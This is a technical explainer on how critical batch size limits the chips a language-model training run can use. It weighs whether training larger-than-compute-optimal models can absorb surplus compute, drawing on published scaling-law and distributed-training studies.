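# Training larger-than-compute-optimal models when critical batch size limits how many chips a run can use

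## Why extra chips can go unused in a training run

A large language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In each training step, a cluster of chips runs text through the model, compares the predictions with what actually came next, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times.

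Each training step starts from the parameters produced by the previous step, so extra chips can help a step process more data or finish sooner, but they cannot run several steps at once. A developer with a deadline may therefore have more chips than one run can use well. One way to use the surplus is to train a larger model, which requires more arithmetic per step. The model is then larger than the size that gives the best result per unit of computation.

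### Tokens, batches, steps and compute

Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed during training, including repeats. The batch size b is the number of tokens the model processes before each parameter update. Each update is called a step, so a run takes S = D/b steps.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate of what this costs. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, so the training compute of a whole run is

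C ≈ 6ND = 6NbS

measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The estimate holds for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

### The balance between parameters and tokens

A fixed amount of compute can pay for a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. Researchers judge the result by the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

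L = E + A/N^α + G/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens.

The best split follows from a small thought experiment. Raise N by 1 per cent; with C fixed, D must fall by about 1 per cent. The parameter penalty shrinks by α per cent of itself and the token penalty grows by β per cent of itself. If the gain exceeds the loss, the model was too small, and if it falls short, the model was too big. At the best point the two cancel:

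αA/N^α = βG/D^β

A run that meets this condition is compute-optimal, or Chinchilla-optimal, after the model that Hoffmann's team built to test the idea. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. A model with more parameters and fewer tokens than the condition requires is undertrained.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the formula as first printed fitted them badly. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding had worsened the fit. The paper's own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, G = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the formula gives around 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the faulty fit. This agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

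### What a larger batch buys

How long a training run takes depends partly on how many chips can work on each step. The usual way to divide a step among chips is data parallelism. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes this as giving each of several copies of the model a share of the batch. Each copy uses its share to compute a gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would lower the loss. The copies then combine their gradients over the network and all make the same update.

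Twice as many chips can therefore process a batch twice as large in about the same time. Whether this speeds up learning depends on how much the extra tokens improve the gradient. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all text. Doubling a small batch improves the estimate a good deal, but doubling a very large one changes it very little, just as an election poll gains far more from going from twenty people to forty than from one million to two million.

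McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. In their model, one step at batch size b achieves a fraction 1/(1 + b_noise/b) of the progress that a noiseless gradient would allow, where b_noise measures how noisy the gradients are. If b_noise stayed constant through a run, reaching a given loss would take S = S_min(1 + b_noise/b) steps, with S_min the number needed at unlimited batch size. Multiply by b and the tokens come out as D = D_min(1 + b/b_noise), where D_min is the fewest tokens that could reach that loss. Averaging over a real run, in which the noise grows as the loss falls, McCandlish and colleagues arrived at the same shape:

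(S/S_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1

They defined the critical batch size from the fitted curve as b_crit = D_min/S_min. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, rearrange the trade-off into the form that is easiest to use:

D = D_min(1 + b/b_crit)

Take a target loss that needs at least 10 trillion tokens and at least 100,000 steps, so that b_crit is 100 million tokens.

| Batch size | Tokens needed | Steps needed |
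|---|---|---|
| 10 million (a tenth of b_crit) | 11 trillion | 1,100,000 |
| 100 million (b_crit) | 20 trillion | 200,000 |
| 1 billion (ten times b_crit) | 110 trillion | 110,000 |

Increasing the batch size is worthwhile up to b_crit. Going from a tenth of b_crit to b_crit cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and slightly less than doubles the tokens. At b_crit, the run uses twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Another tenfold increase is much less worthwhile, because it takes ten times the chips and 5.5 times the compute to make the run 45 per cent shorter. No batch size can bring the run below 100,000 steps.

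Bergsma and colleagues trained a model of 3.3 billion parameters twice. With batches of about 4 million tokens, it needed 76.5 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.169. With batches twice as large, it needed 99.8 billion tokens to reach nearly the same loss. Doubling the batch size therefore required 30 per cent more tokens and cut the number of steps by 35 per cent. It would have halved the steps if the number of tokens had stayed the same.

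They also point to an older case, the retraining of the language model BERT with an optimiser built for large batches. Their fit puts the critical batch size for that run at about 12 million tokens. The formula predicts that going from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens would cut the number of steps by nearly 30 per cent, but the developers of that run reported no speed-up.

McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge "many unfounded assumptions" in their derivation of the formula and rely on tests across eight tasks, where the noise measure predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, objects that the formula makes a batch of one the most efficient choice, whereas with AdamW, the standard optimiser, the best batch grows with the number of training tokens. Bergsma and colleagues also found that very small batches did worse than the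 formula's curve predicts. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) calls the mechanism behind the critical batch size "no longer valid in current pre-training regimes" and proposes a different curve.

The small-batch failure matters little here, because surplus chips push a run towards large batches, and D_min can be defined as the number of tokens needed at the best batch size. Schaipp's replacement law also limits how much larger batches can help. It has separate penalty terms for steps and batch size, so when the number of steps is fixed, part of the loss remains however large the batch becomes. The existence of a limit seems well supported, though its exact position is much less certain.

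### When batch size binds

If a training run has a deadline and each step takes some minimum time, dividing the time available by that minimum gives the maximum number of steps. Batch size becomes a limit when, at that number of steps, a larger batch would add too little learning to justify the extra chips. The number of training tokens is the number of steps times the batch size in tokens, so limits on both also limit the tokens.

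The trade-off formula gives the size of the cap. The useful tokens in a run, meaning the number that would have done the same work at a small batch size, come to Sb/(1 + b/b_crit). For a given b_crit this can never exceed S × b_crit. With 200,000 steps and a critical batch of 100 million, training at the critical batch does the work of 10 trillion tokens. Ten times the batch, on ten times the chips, does the work of 18 trillion, and the ceiling is 20 trillion. (The critical batch itself rises with the amount of training, which softens the cap without removing it.)

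The batch size limit takes effect gradually. Making the batch 1 per cent larger yields 0.83 per cent more useful tokens at a fifth of b_crit, 0.5 per cent at b_crit and 0.09 per cent at ten times b_crit. Planners have to choose the point at which they treat the limit as binding, and different studies choose different points.

In the compute formula C ≈ 6NbS, the deadline fixes the number of steps S and the critical batch size fixes the batch size b, so only the parameter count N can grow. Doubling the parameters doubles the arithmetic per token, and twice as many chips can share that arithmetic by splitting up the model, provided that each step takes no longer. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, steps and layers have to run one after another, while the batch and the width of the layers can be spread across chips.

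### A reference run

The comparisons that follow use the example of a dense model trained with 10^27 FLOP in three months. Its dimensions are calculated from published fits and do not appear in the original sources.

With the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, the compute-optimal model has 3.3 trillion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens, about 15 tokens per parameter. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) fitted a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the amount of training data. Bergsma and colleagues read that formula in tokens, which gives a critical batch size of about 63 million tokens. At that batch size, the run takes 800,000 steps, so finishing in three months allows about 10 seconds per step.

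| Quantity | Reference run |
|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | 10^27 FLOP |
| Parameters (N) | 3.3 trillion |
| Training tokens (D) | 50 trillion |
| Batch size (b) | 63 million tokens |
| Steps (S) | 800,000 |
| Step time | about 10 seconds |

The run needs about 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second. At 8-bit precision, that would take about 64,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at their theoretical peak, or about 160,000 sustaining 40 per cent of it.

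These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues went up to about 16 billion parameters and about 500 billion tokens, so the reference run has some 200 times as many parameters and 100 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues used models of at most 1.2 billion parameters and took their target losses from runs of at most about 25 billion tokens, a two-thousandth of the reference run. The figures also depend on the choice of loss fit. With the original coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues, even unrounded, the same 10^27 FLOP would give 1.2 trillion parameters and 137 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues give good reasons to discard that fit, but the gap shows how much a modest change in the exponents affects the result when extrapolating this far.

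The batch figure is also uncertain because the forecasts Zhang and colleagues printed match their formula only if D is in millions of tokens and the batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. With those units, the critical batch is closer to 49 million tokens, and the run has about a million steps of 7 to 8 seconds each.

The larger issue is that definitions of the critical batch size differ. Zhang and colleagues place it where a run needs 20 per cent more tokens than the minimum, while b_crit in the trade-off formula is the point where a run needs 100 per cent more. The formula puts b_crit at five times Zhang's threshold, or about 315 million tokens, and the law that Bergsma and colleagues fitted to their own runs puts it at about 206 million. Waste is therefore only starting to be noticeable at a batch of 63 million, and a developer in a hurry could go well past that size. At 63 million, training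 on 50 trillion tokens achieves only what about 42 trillion would at a small batch size, and the reference figures don't account for this loss.

With ten times the compute for the run, the compute-optimal number of tokens grows about 3.1 times, but under the batch law the batch can grow only 1.7 times. The number of steps therefore rises to about 1.45 million, and each step must finish in 5.4 seconds to meet the same three-month deadline. If the hardware cannot run steps that fast, ten times the chips will not complete a compute-optimal run in time.

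Suppose a second cluster of the same size becomes available for the reference run, but the run is still limited to 800,000 steps with a batch of 63 million tokens, or about 50 trillion tokens in total. Under those limits, data parallelism cannot use the second cluster. Training a model of 6.6 trillion parameters on the same 50 trillion tokens would keep both clusters busy, but the model would be undertrained, at fewer than 8 tokens per parameter. Under the loss law, the best use of the doubled compute is a model of 4.7 trillion parameters trained on 71 trillion tokens, which is more tokens than the limits allow. The question is whether to use the extra chips to train a larger model anyway.

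## Whether a larger model raises the batch size limit

The second cluster would be easier to use if a larger model could also learn from larger batches. The extra chips could then be used partly to add parameters and partly to train on more tokens, leaving the model less undertrained. McCandlish and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues tied the critical batch size to the loss, so a model with lower loss could use a larger batch, whatever the model's size. Zhang and colleagues and Bergsma and colleagues tied it to the number of training tokens, so enlarging only the model would not raise it. The measurements support the second view, though they come from small models.

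### The argument from loss

McCandlish and colleagues start from how much a single step can lower the loss. Suppose a step of size ε follows the gradient estimated from a batch of size b. The expected change in the loss is then

−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/b)

G is the gradient over all text, H describes how sharply the loss curves, and Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples differ from one another. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and part of it is noise that shrinks as the batch grows. Choosing the best ε gives their formula for the progress of one step, in which the noise measure is

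b_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

If the loss curved equally in every direction, this would reduce to tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. This simpler ratio is the gradient noise scale that researchers usually measure.

The numerator and denominator of the noise scale both sum contributions from every parameter, so the number of parameters roughly cancels. The noise scale rises during training because the true gradient shrinks while the gradients from individual examples continue to differ. McCandlish and colleagues therefore expected larger models to have a larger noise scale only because they reach a lower loss. They tested this on LSTMs, an older kind of language model, and found that models of every size had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss.

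Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in two sizes of Transformer, the design behind current language models. They fitted the critical batch size, in tokens, as

b_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76

Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by 13 per cent. Since the loss in their experiments fell as C^−0.05, where C is training compute, the critical batch size would grow as C^0.24. They advised developers to put most new compute into parameters, so tokens would grow slowly and the number of steps would grow only as C^0.03. A run with a thousand times the compute would then need about 23 per cent more steps. Had that held up, deadlines would hardly constrain training. But they were "not especially confident" in the batch formula far outside the losses they had explored.

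Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use slower growth, with the critical batch size rising as the sixth root of compute. This is close to the growth expected if the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss (the part of the loss above E). Along the compute-optimal path, reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the critical batch size would grow as C^0.18 with Besiroglu and colleagues' values of α and β, and as C^0.15 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original values. An exponent of one-sixth, or about 0.17, lies between the two.

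### The argument from tokens

Compute-optimal runs cannot show whether the critical batch size depends on parameters, tokens or loss, because parameters and tokens increase together while loss falls. For ten times the compute, the critical batch size grows by a factor of 1.7 under Kaplan's exponent, 1.5 under the sixth-root rule, and 1.7 under the token law of Zhang and colleagues. Only runs that depart from the compute-optimal balance can separate the effects of the three quantities.

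Zhang and colleagues did such runs with models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They recorded the loss each model reached with batches of 256 sequences, or about 131,000 tokens, then counted how many steps it took to reach the same loss with larger batches. They kept the learning rate constant and averaged the parameters over time, so they didn't have to fix the length of a run in advance.

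When parameters (N) and tokens (D) grew together, the batch size limit grew as N^0.47. It grew about as fast when the model stayed at 302 million parameters and the tokens varied from 0.28 to 4 times the compute-optimal number. Those runs gave the D^0.47 law used for the reference run. When the tokens stayed at 3.07 billion and the model grew, the limit grew only as N^0.087.

The difference is clearest for the largest model, which has 1.2 billion parameters. The fits give a critical batch size of about 1.3 million tokens when it trains on a compute-optimal 24 billion tokens, and about 0.6 million when it trains on 3.07 billion, under three tokens per parameter.

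These results allow a rough test of Kaplan's formula. In the loss fit of Besiroglu and colleagues, increasing model size from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters at 3.07 billion tokens lowers the loss from 3.21 to 2.86. Kaplan's formula predicts that this raises the batch size limit by 74 per cent, but Zhang's fit gives only 20 per cent. Across the fourteenfold range of tokens, Kaplan's formula predicts a 2.4-fold increase in the limit, while Zhang's fit gives a 3.5-fold increase. These numbers are approximate because the loss fit comes from different text, but a rule based on loss alone appears to give too much weight to model size and too little to tokens.

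Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that as a network with suitable settings becomes very wide, its learning curve at any given batch size approaches a fixed curve, so the critical batch size should stop changing beyond some width. In a simple regression problem, they found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the data size D, with an exponent between 0 and ½ when noise dominates the error. They also enlarged a 151-million-parameter model to 604 million parameters, once by widening it and once by adding layers, and the batch size curves overlapped.

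Bergsma and colleagues found a similar law with a different method. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, using a learning rate that declined to zero, as is usual in practice. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against tokens, used it to find the tokens needed to reach a chosen loss, and calculated b_crit from the trade-off formula. They found that b_crit was roughly 96 × D_min^0.462 tokens, whatever the model size. When they plotted the same critical batch sizes against loss, the points fell on parallel lines, one for each model size.

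The two views can be partly reconciled. Kaplan and colleagues expected the noise scale to grow without bound as the loss approached its minimum. A model of finite size has a minimum loss of E + A/N^α, which is lower for a larger model. At equal loss, the larger model is further from its minimum, so its gradient should be stronger relative to the noise and its critical batch size smaller. This prediction conflicts with the equal-loss measurements on LSTMs and Transformers, but those could easily have missed a modest difference. McCandlish and colleagues claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy for the noise scale, and Kaplan and colleagues compared only two model sizes.

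The loss law that Schaipp proposes, with its separate terms for batch size and steps, builds in the same idea:

L = E + A/N^α + P/b^p + Q/S^q

In this scaling law, limited model size adds A/N^α to the loss, so a limited batch size and a limited number of steps can add only what remains of the target loss. Schaipp fitted the law to 246 runs and then used the fitted formula to repeat Zhang's comparisons. At 3.07 billion tokens, the curve of steps against batch size hardly moved as the model grew from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but it moved a good deal when the number of tokens changed.

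This support is weaker than it looks because the formula gives batch size and steps the same coefficients for every model, so the best batch size for a given number of tokens cannot depend on N. The fit also put E at about zero, which is impossible for real text, and it predicted losses poorly at the smallest and largest token budgets. Schaipp warns against using the law to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

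### What doubling the model does to the limit

A developer who doubles the size of the reference model can either keep its 50 trillion training tokens and aim for a lower loss, or aim for the original loss and stop sooner. Under the loss fit of Besiroglu and colleagues, the doubled model reaches the original loss after about 29 trillion tokens. That is 57 per cent of the original 50 trillion, and the run uses 15 per cent more compute than the original.

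| Rule for the critical batch size | Double N, same tokens | Double N, same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's formula in total loss | +1% | no change |
| Inversely proportional to reducible loss | +12% | no change |
| Zhang's fits for tokens and model size combined | +6% | −18% |
| Bergsma's law in tokens alone | no change | −23% |

If the number of training tokens stays the same, the dispute hardly matters. Even under the rule that allows the most growth, doubling the model's size raises the batch size limit by only 12 per cent, so nearly all of the work for the second cluster has to come from the extra parameters.

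The dispute matters more for a developer who wants the same loss sooner. If loss sets the limit, the larger model can keep the compute-optimal model's batch of 63 million tokens, and the number of steps falls from 800,000 to about 460,000 (57 per cent). If tokens set it, the batch has to shrink to about 48 million tokens (77 per cent), and the steps fall only to about 600,000 (75 per cent). If the step time stays the same, a model twice the size can use twice as many chips with the full batch, but only about 1.5 times as many with the smaller batch.

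Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45 per cent fewer steps to reach the same loss but uses 20 per cent more compute. That figure assumes that models with the same loss have the same batch size limit. If the limit instead scales as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, the larger model needs about 27 per cent fewer steps.

The exact exponent makes little difference here. When Bergsma and colleagues fitted all their runs, including the largest, they got an exponent between about 0.49 and 0.53, which would make the doubled model's limit about 75 per cent of the original instead of 77. The assumption that the limit doesn't depend on model size matters more. For undertrained models, the evidence for it comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues, because Bergsma and colleagues fitted their law only to models with at least 20 tokens per parameter.

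### How far apart the laws are

Some published laws describe the critical batch size, and others describe the optimal batch size, which is smaller and gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and number of tokens. Extrapolating the laws to the reference run gives very different batch sizes.

| Law | Batch size it describes | Formula, in tokens | Evidence | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Critical (100% extra tokens) | 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76 | Transformers of two sizes | 10 million |
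| Zhang and colleagues | Critical (20% extra tokens) | 22.91 × D^0.47 | A 302-million-parameter model, up to 25 billion tokens | 63 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Critical (100% extra tokens) | 96 × D^0.462 | Models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters | 206 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal | 63 × D^0.383 | The same set of models | 11 million |
| Schaipp | Optimal | 0.667 × D^0.566 | 246 runs at several sizes and token budgets | 38 million |

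Kaplan's formula is the least suited to this use because it depends on total loss, which cannot fall below E. With E at about 1.82, the formula caps the critical batch size at about 12 million tokens for any model. The two optimal-batch laws both give batch sizes that grow with D and do not depend on N, but at 50 trillion tokens their results differ more than threefold.

An earlier law from the Chinese company DeepSeek scales the optimal batch size with compute, as C^0.327, and gives about 200 million tokens for the reference run. By that law, doubling the model's size at fixed tokens would raise the optimal batch size by 25 per cent. Bergsma and colleagues found that compute predicts the optimal batch size well only among models with the same size or the same ratio of tokens to parameters. They conclude that compute works as a substitute for tokens in those cases. This substitution fails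 for an undertrained model.

### What large batches cost in practice

Bergsma and colleagues measured the penalty for large batches on a 610-million-parameter model. They trained it on 12.1 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, and for each size they retuned the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. Under their law, the critical batch size for this run is a little over 4 million tokens.

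| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 23,400 | 2.563 | none |
| 1.0 million | 11,700 | 2.570 | 0.007 |
| 2.1 million | 5,900 | 2.592 | 0.029 |
| 4.1 million | 2,900 | 2.637 | 0.074 |
| 8.3 million | 1,500 | 2.733 | 0.170 |
| 16.5 million | 730 | 2.891 | 0.328 |

The first and last doublings of the batch size both halve the number of steps, but the first barely raises the loss, while the last raises it by 0.158. At the largest batch size, the usual weight decay would have given a loss of 2.923. Tuning the weight decay lowers this, but offsets only a small part of the increase caused by the larger batch.

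Schaipp estimated the range of batch sizes that waste no more than 5 per cent of the compute relative to the optimum. The largest batch in that range is roughly four times the smallest. A developer short of time would accept more waste, since the alternative may be to leave chips idle.

### Growth during training and batch schedules

The largest useful batch changes during training, although the laws above give one number for a whole run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly on OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took saved copies of a model from different points in training and trained each copy for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the local critical batch size as the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches.

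The measured batch size limit began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The curves for models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters looked much alike, which is further evidence that model size has little effect on the limit. In the same tests, the gradient noise scale underestimated the measured limit by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with Adam and similar optimizers, which rescale each parameter's update.

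The levelling off is hard to reconcile with the token laws. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with growth as the square root of D. If the limit stopped at 17 million tokens, the reference run would need about 3 million steps to process its 50 trillion tokens, and each step would have to take under 3 seconds to meet the deadline. Their test may also understate the limit late in training, because its window of 2 billion tokens is only about 120 steps at a batch of 17 million, which leaves little time to recover from the sudden change in batch size. They acknowledge that a longer window could give larger values.

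A developer can respond to this growth by starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens this way. They started with about 4 million tokens per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They then trained the model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero, and compared it with two runs at fixed batch sizes.

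| Batch size | Steps saved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million throughout | none | 2.5486 |
| 4 million, rising to 17 million | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 17 million throughout | 75% | 2.5506 |

The schedule saved 43 per cent of the steps and ended with a slightly lower loss than the small-batch run. The run with large batches throughout is at least as interesting for a developer with surplus chips, because it saved 75 per cent of the steps and its final loss was only 0.002 higher. On a set of question-answering tests, its loss on the correct answers was about 2 per cent higher than the small-batch run's. There was only one run of each kind, so differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance.

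Batch size schedules also leave many chips underused early in training. In the run with rising batches, the first 168 billion tokens, about a quarter of the total, took 45 per cent of the steps. Extra chips can shorten that phase only if they make each small-batch step faster. A larger model would give them more arithmetic per step, but neither size of OLMo model could use large batches early on.

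### The choice of optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters, and a better optimizer may make better use of a large batch. Most of the measurements above come from Adam or its variant AdamW. Schaipp cites work by the company Essential AI showing that Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each layer's parameters as a matrix, allows larger batches.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, compared five optimizers, including Adam, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, at batch sizes of 128,000 to 2 million tokens. Each run used about 1.7 billion tokens, and they retuned every optimizer at every batch size. SOAP gave the lowest loss at batch sizes up to 1 million tokens, by as much as 0.012. At 2 million it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens but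 0.0037 higher at 2 million.

Bergsma's law predicts a critical batch size of about 1.8 million tokens for a run of that length, so Shampoo began to outperform the other optimizers close to the limit measured with AdamW. The study ranks optimizers by final loss and does not measure a critical batch size for each, so it does not show how far Shampoo would move the limit. Its runs are also far smaller than a frontier run.

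Another experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests why the optimizer matters. They raised the batch size sixteenfold partway through training a model with Muon, which made the loss higher than it would have been at the old batch size. They then kept small-batch updates only in the 768 directions (combinations of parameters) in which the loss curved most sharply, out of about 85 million. For most of the run, this removed between 35 and 59.5 per cent of the extra loss over the next 8 per cent of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3 per cent. Much of the short-term increase in loss from a large batch therefore came from a very small fraction of directions, and an optimizer that handled those directions better might use larger batches without a larger model.

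The same study shows that poor tuning can easily make the limit look lower than it is. Dang and colleagues tested 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings as the batch grows, and the best rule changed with the batch size. At batch sizes of 1 million tokens or more, two rules derived from theory did worse than leaving the settings unchanged.

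## How many chips a larger model can absorb

Since a larger model barely raises the batch size limit, a second cluster is useful mainly if its chips can share the arithmetic of the extra parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's theory of distributed training suggests that they can, as long as the extra parameters make the layers wider. It also suggests that, at the scale of the reference run, the same chips could instead make each step faster with the model unchanged.

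### How chips divide a model

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies the numbers representing each token by large matrices of parameters. Chips can compute different parts of the result at the same time, so a wider layer can use more chips. Adding layers mostly makes the computation take longer, because layers have to run in order.

Besides data parallelism, developers have three ways to divide the work. Tensor parallelism splits the model by width, so each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and the chips combine their partial results after nearly every multiplication. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth, so each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its output to the next group. Expert parallelism puts different groups of parameters on different chips, and applies only to sparse models, in which each token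 uses only some of the parameters.

Pipeline parallelism leaves less of the batch to divide among data-parallel copies of the model. If the whole batch moved through the pipeline together, only one stage would be working at any moment, so developers split it into microbatches and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, chips are idle 47 per cent of the time with 8 microbatches and 10 per cent with 64. A newer schedule removes the idle time but needs about twice as many microbatches as stages.

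Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work, gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64 copies of the model, cut each into 8 pipeline stages and split each stage's width 8 ways, for a total of 4,096 chips. Splits by width usually stay inside one server because they need the most communication. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes training the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus on up to 4,096 chips. The team fixed the width split at four, the number of chips in each server, and varied the numbers of copies and pipeline stages.

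### The two limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how large a cluster can grow before moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip works efficiently only if its piece of each multiplication is large enough. Call the smallest efficient piece a d′ by d′ block of parameters applied to b′ tokens at once. For a dense model, the largest efficient cluster then follows from three counts:

- The width of a layer splits into d_model × d_ff / d′² pieces, where d_model and d_ff are the two dimensions of its parameter grids.
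- The depth splits into L_layers stages, one for each layer.
- The batch splits among b/(2 × L_layers × b′) copies of the model, because each copy needs two microbatches per stage.

Multiplying the three makes the number of layers cancel. Each extra pipeline stage adds chips to every copy of the model, but the extra microbatches it needs reduce the number of copies by the same proportion. Only width and batch size remain. Since the simplified model has N = 2 × L_layers × d_model × d_ff parameters, the result is

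usable chips = bN / (4 × L_layers × d′² × b′)

The number of chips a run can use therefore grows in proportion to bN/L_layers. Doubling the parameters by widening the layers doubles this number, but doubling them by adding layers doesn't change it.

For H100 chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server of eight as one unit and estimate that it needs a block about 26,400 wide and 591 tokens at a time. The reference run has 3.3 trillion parameters and a batch of 63 million tokens, and the depth rule they fitted to the Chinchilla models gives it 211 layers. With these values, the formula allows about 250 copies of 211 stages, with each stage split across 11 servers. That comes to about 600,000 servers, or 4.8 million chips, which is about 15 times the 320,000 or so chips the run needs at the 16-bit precision these values assume, if they work at 40 per cent of their peak.

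To find the largest efficient run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the compute this cluster can deliver in three months equal to the compute a model needs at 20 tokens per parameter. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, this gives about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for H100 servers on an ordinary network. Their full simulation, which lets batch size and depth grow with the model, gives the same figure. In the simulation, the limit is the point where utilization falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

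Beyond this limit, more chips still help, but each one contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips would then do four to five times as much work.

The second limit is absolute because starting a multiplication and sending its result across the network takes about 9 microseconds, however small the multiplication is. Each layer needs two multiplications in sequence in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run can therefore fit at most about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, this allows a model of about 440 trillion parameters and a run of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

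Both figures depend on the square of b/L_layers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their latency estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The theory also tends to be optimistic because it ignores chip failures and assumes ideal use of memory. The largest uncertainty is how fast batches can grow. Epoch AI reports that using Zhang and colleagues' growth rate raises the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

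### What fewer tokens per parameter buys

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens per parameter throughout, but their derivation extends easily to any ratio r. A run on rN tokens takes rN/b steps. If each multiplication takes at least τ seconds, each step takes at least 4 × L_layers × τ seconds. All the steps must fit into the training time t, so

N ≤ bt / (4r × L_layers × τ)

Training compute is 6ND, or 6rN², and substituting the largest N gives

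C ≤ (3/8r) × (bt / (L_layers × τ))²

The efficient limit has the same form as the absolute limit but a different constant, so both scale as 1/r, where r is the number of tokens per parameter. Reducing r from 20 to 5 raises the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to 8 × 10^28 FLOP and the absolute limit from about 2 × 10^31 to 9 × 10^31 FLOP.

Both limits cap the number of tokens a run can process. If batch size and depth stay fixed, the minimum step time doesn't depend on the model's width, so neither does the number of tokens that fit into three months. The efficient limit works similarly, because a model four times as wide needs four times the arithmetic per token but can also use four times as many chips, so it processes tokens at the same rate. With the assumptions above, an efficient three-month run can process about 250 trillion tokens whatever the model's size, so the only way to use more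 compute on them is to add parameters.

However, batch size and depth may not stay fixed. In the Chinchilla models, the number of layers grew as N^0.27. If a developer follows that rule, a larger model takes longer per step, so the run processes fewer tokens before the deadline and, by the token laws, the useful batch shrinks. The table shows how much each effect reduces the number of chips the run can use when the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 20 to 5, using the D^0.47 law for the batch.

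| Assumption | Parameters | Tokens | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and batch fixed | 4.0 times | unchanged | 4.0 times |
| Depth grows as N^0.27, batch fixed | 3.0 times | 0.75 times | 2.2 times |
| Depth grows as N^0.27, batch follows tokens | 2.5 times | 0.63 times | 1.6 times |

Most of the gain depends on holding depth fixed, because then the number of tokens at the limit doesn't fall and the batch doesn't need to shrink. Even the full fourfold gain is small compared with the hundredfold difference between batch laws.

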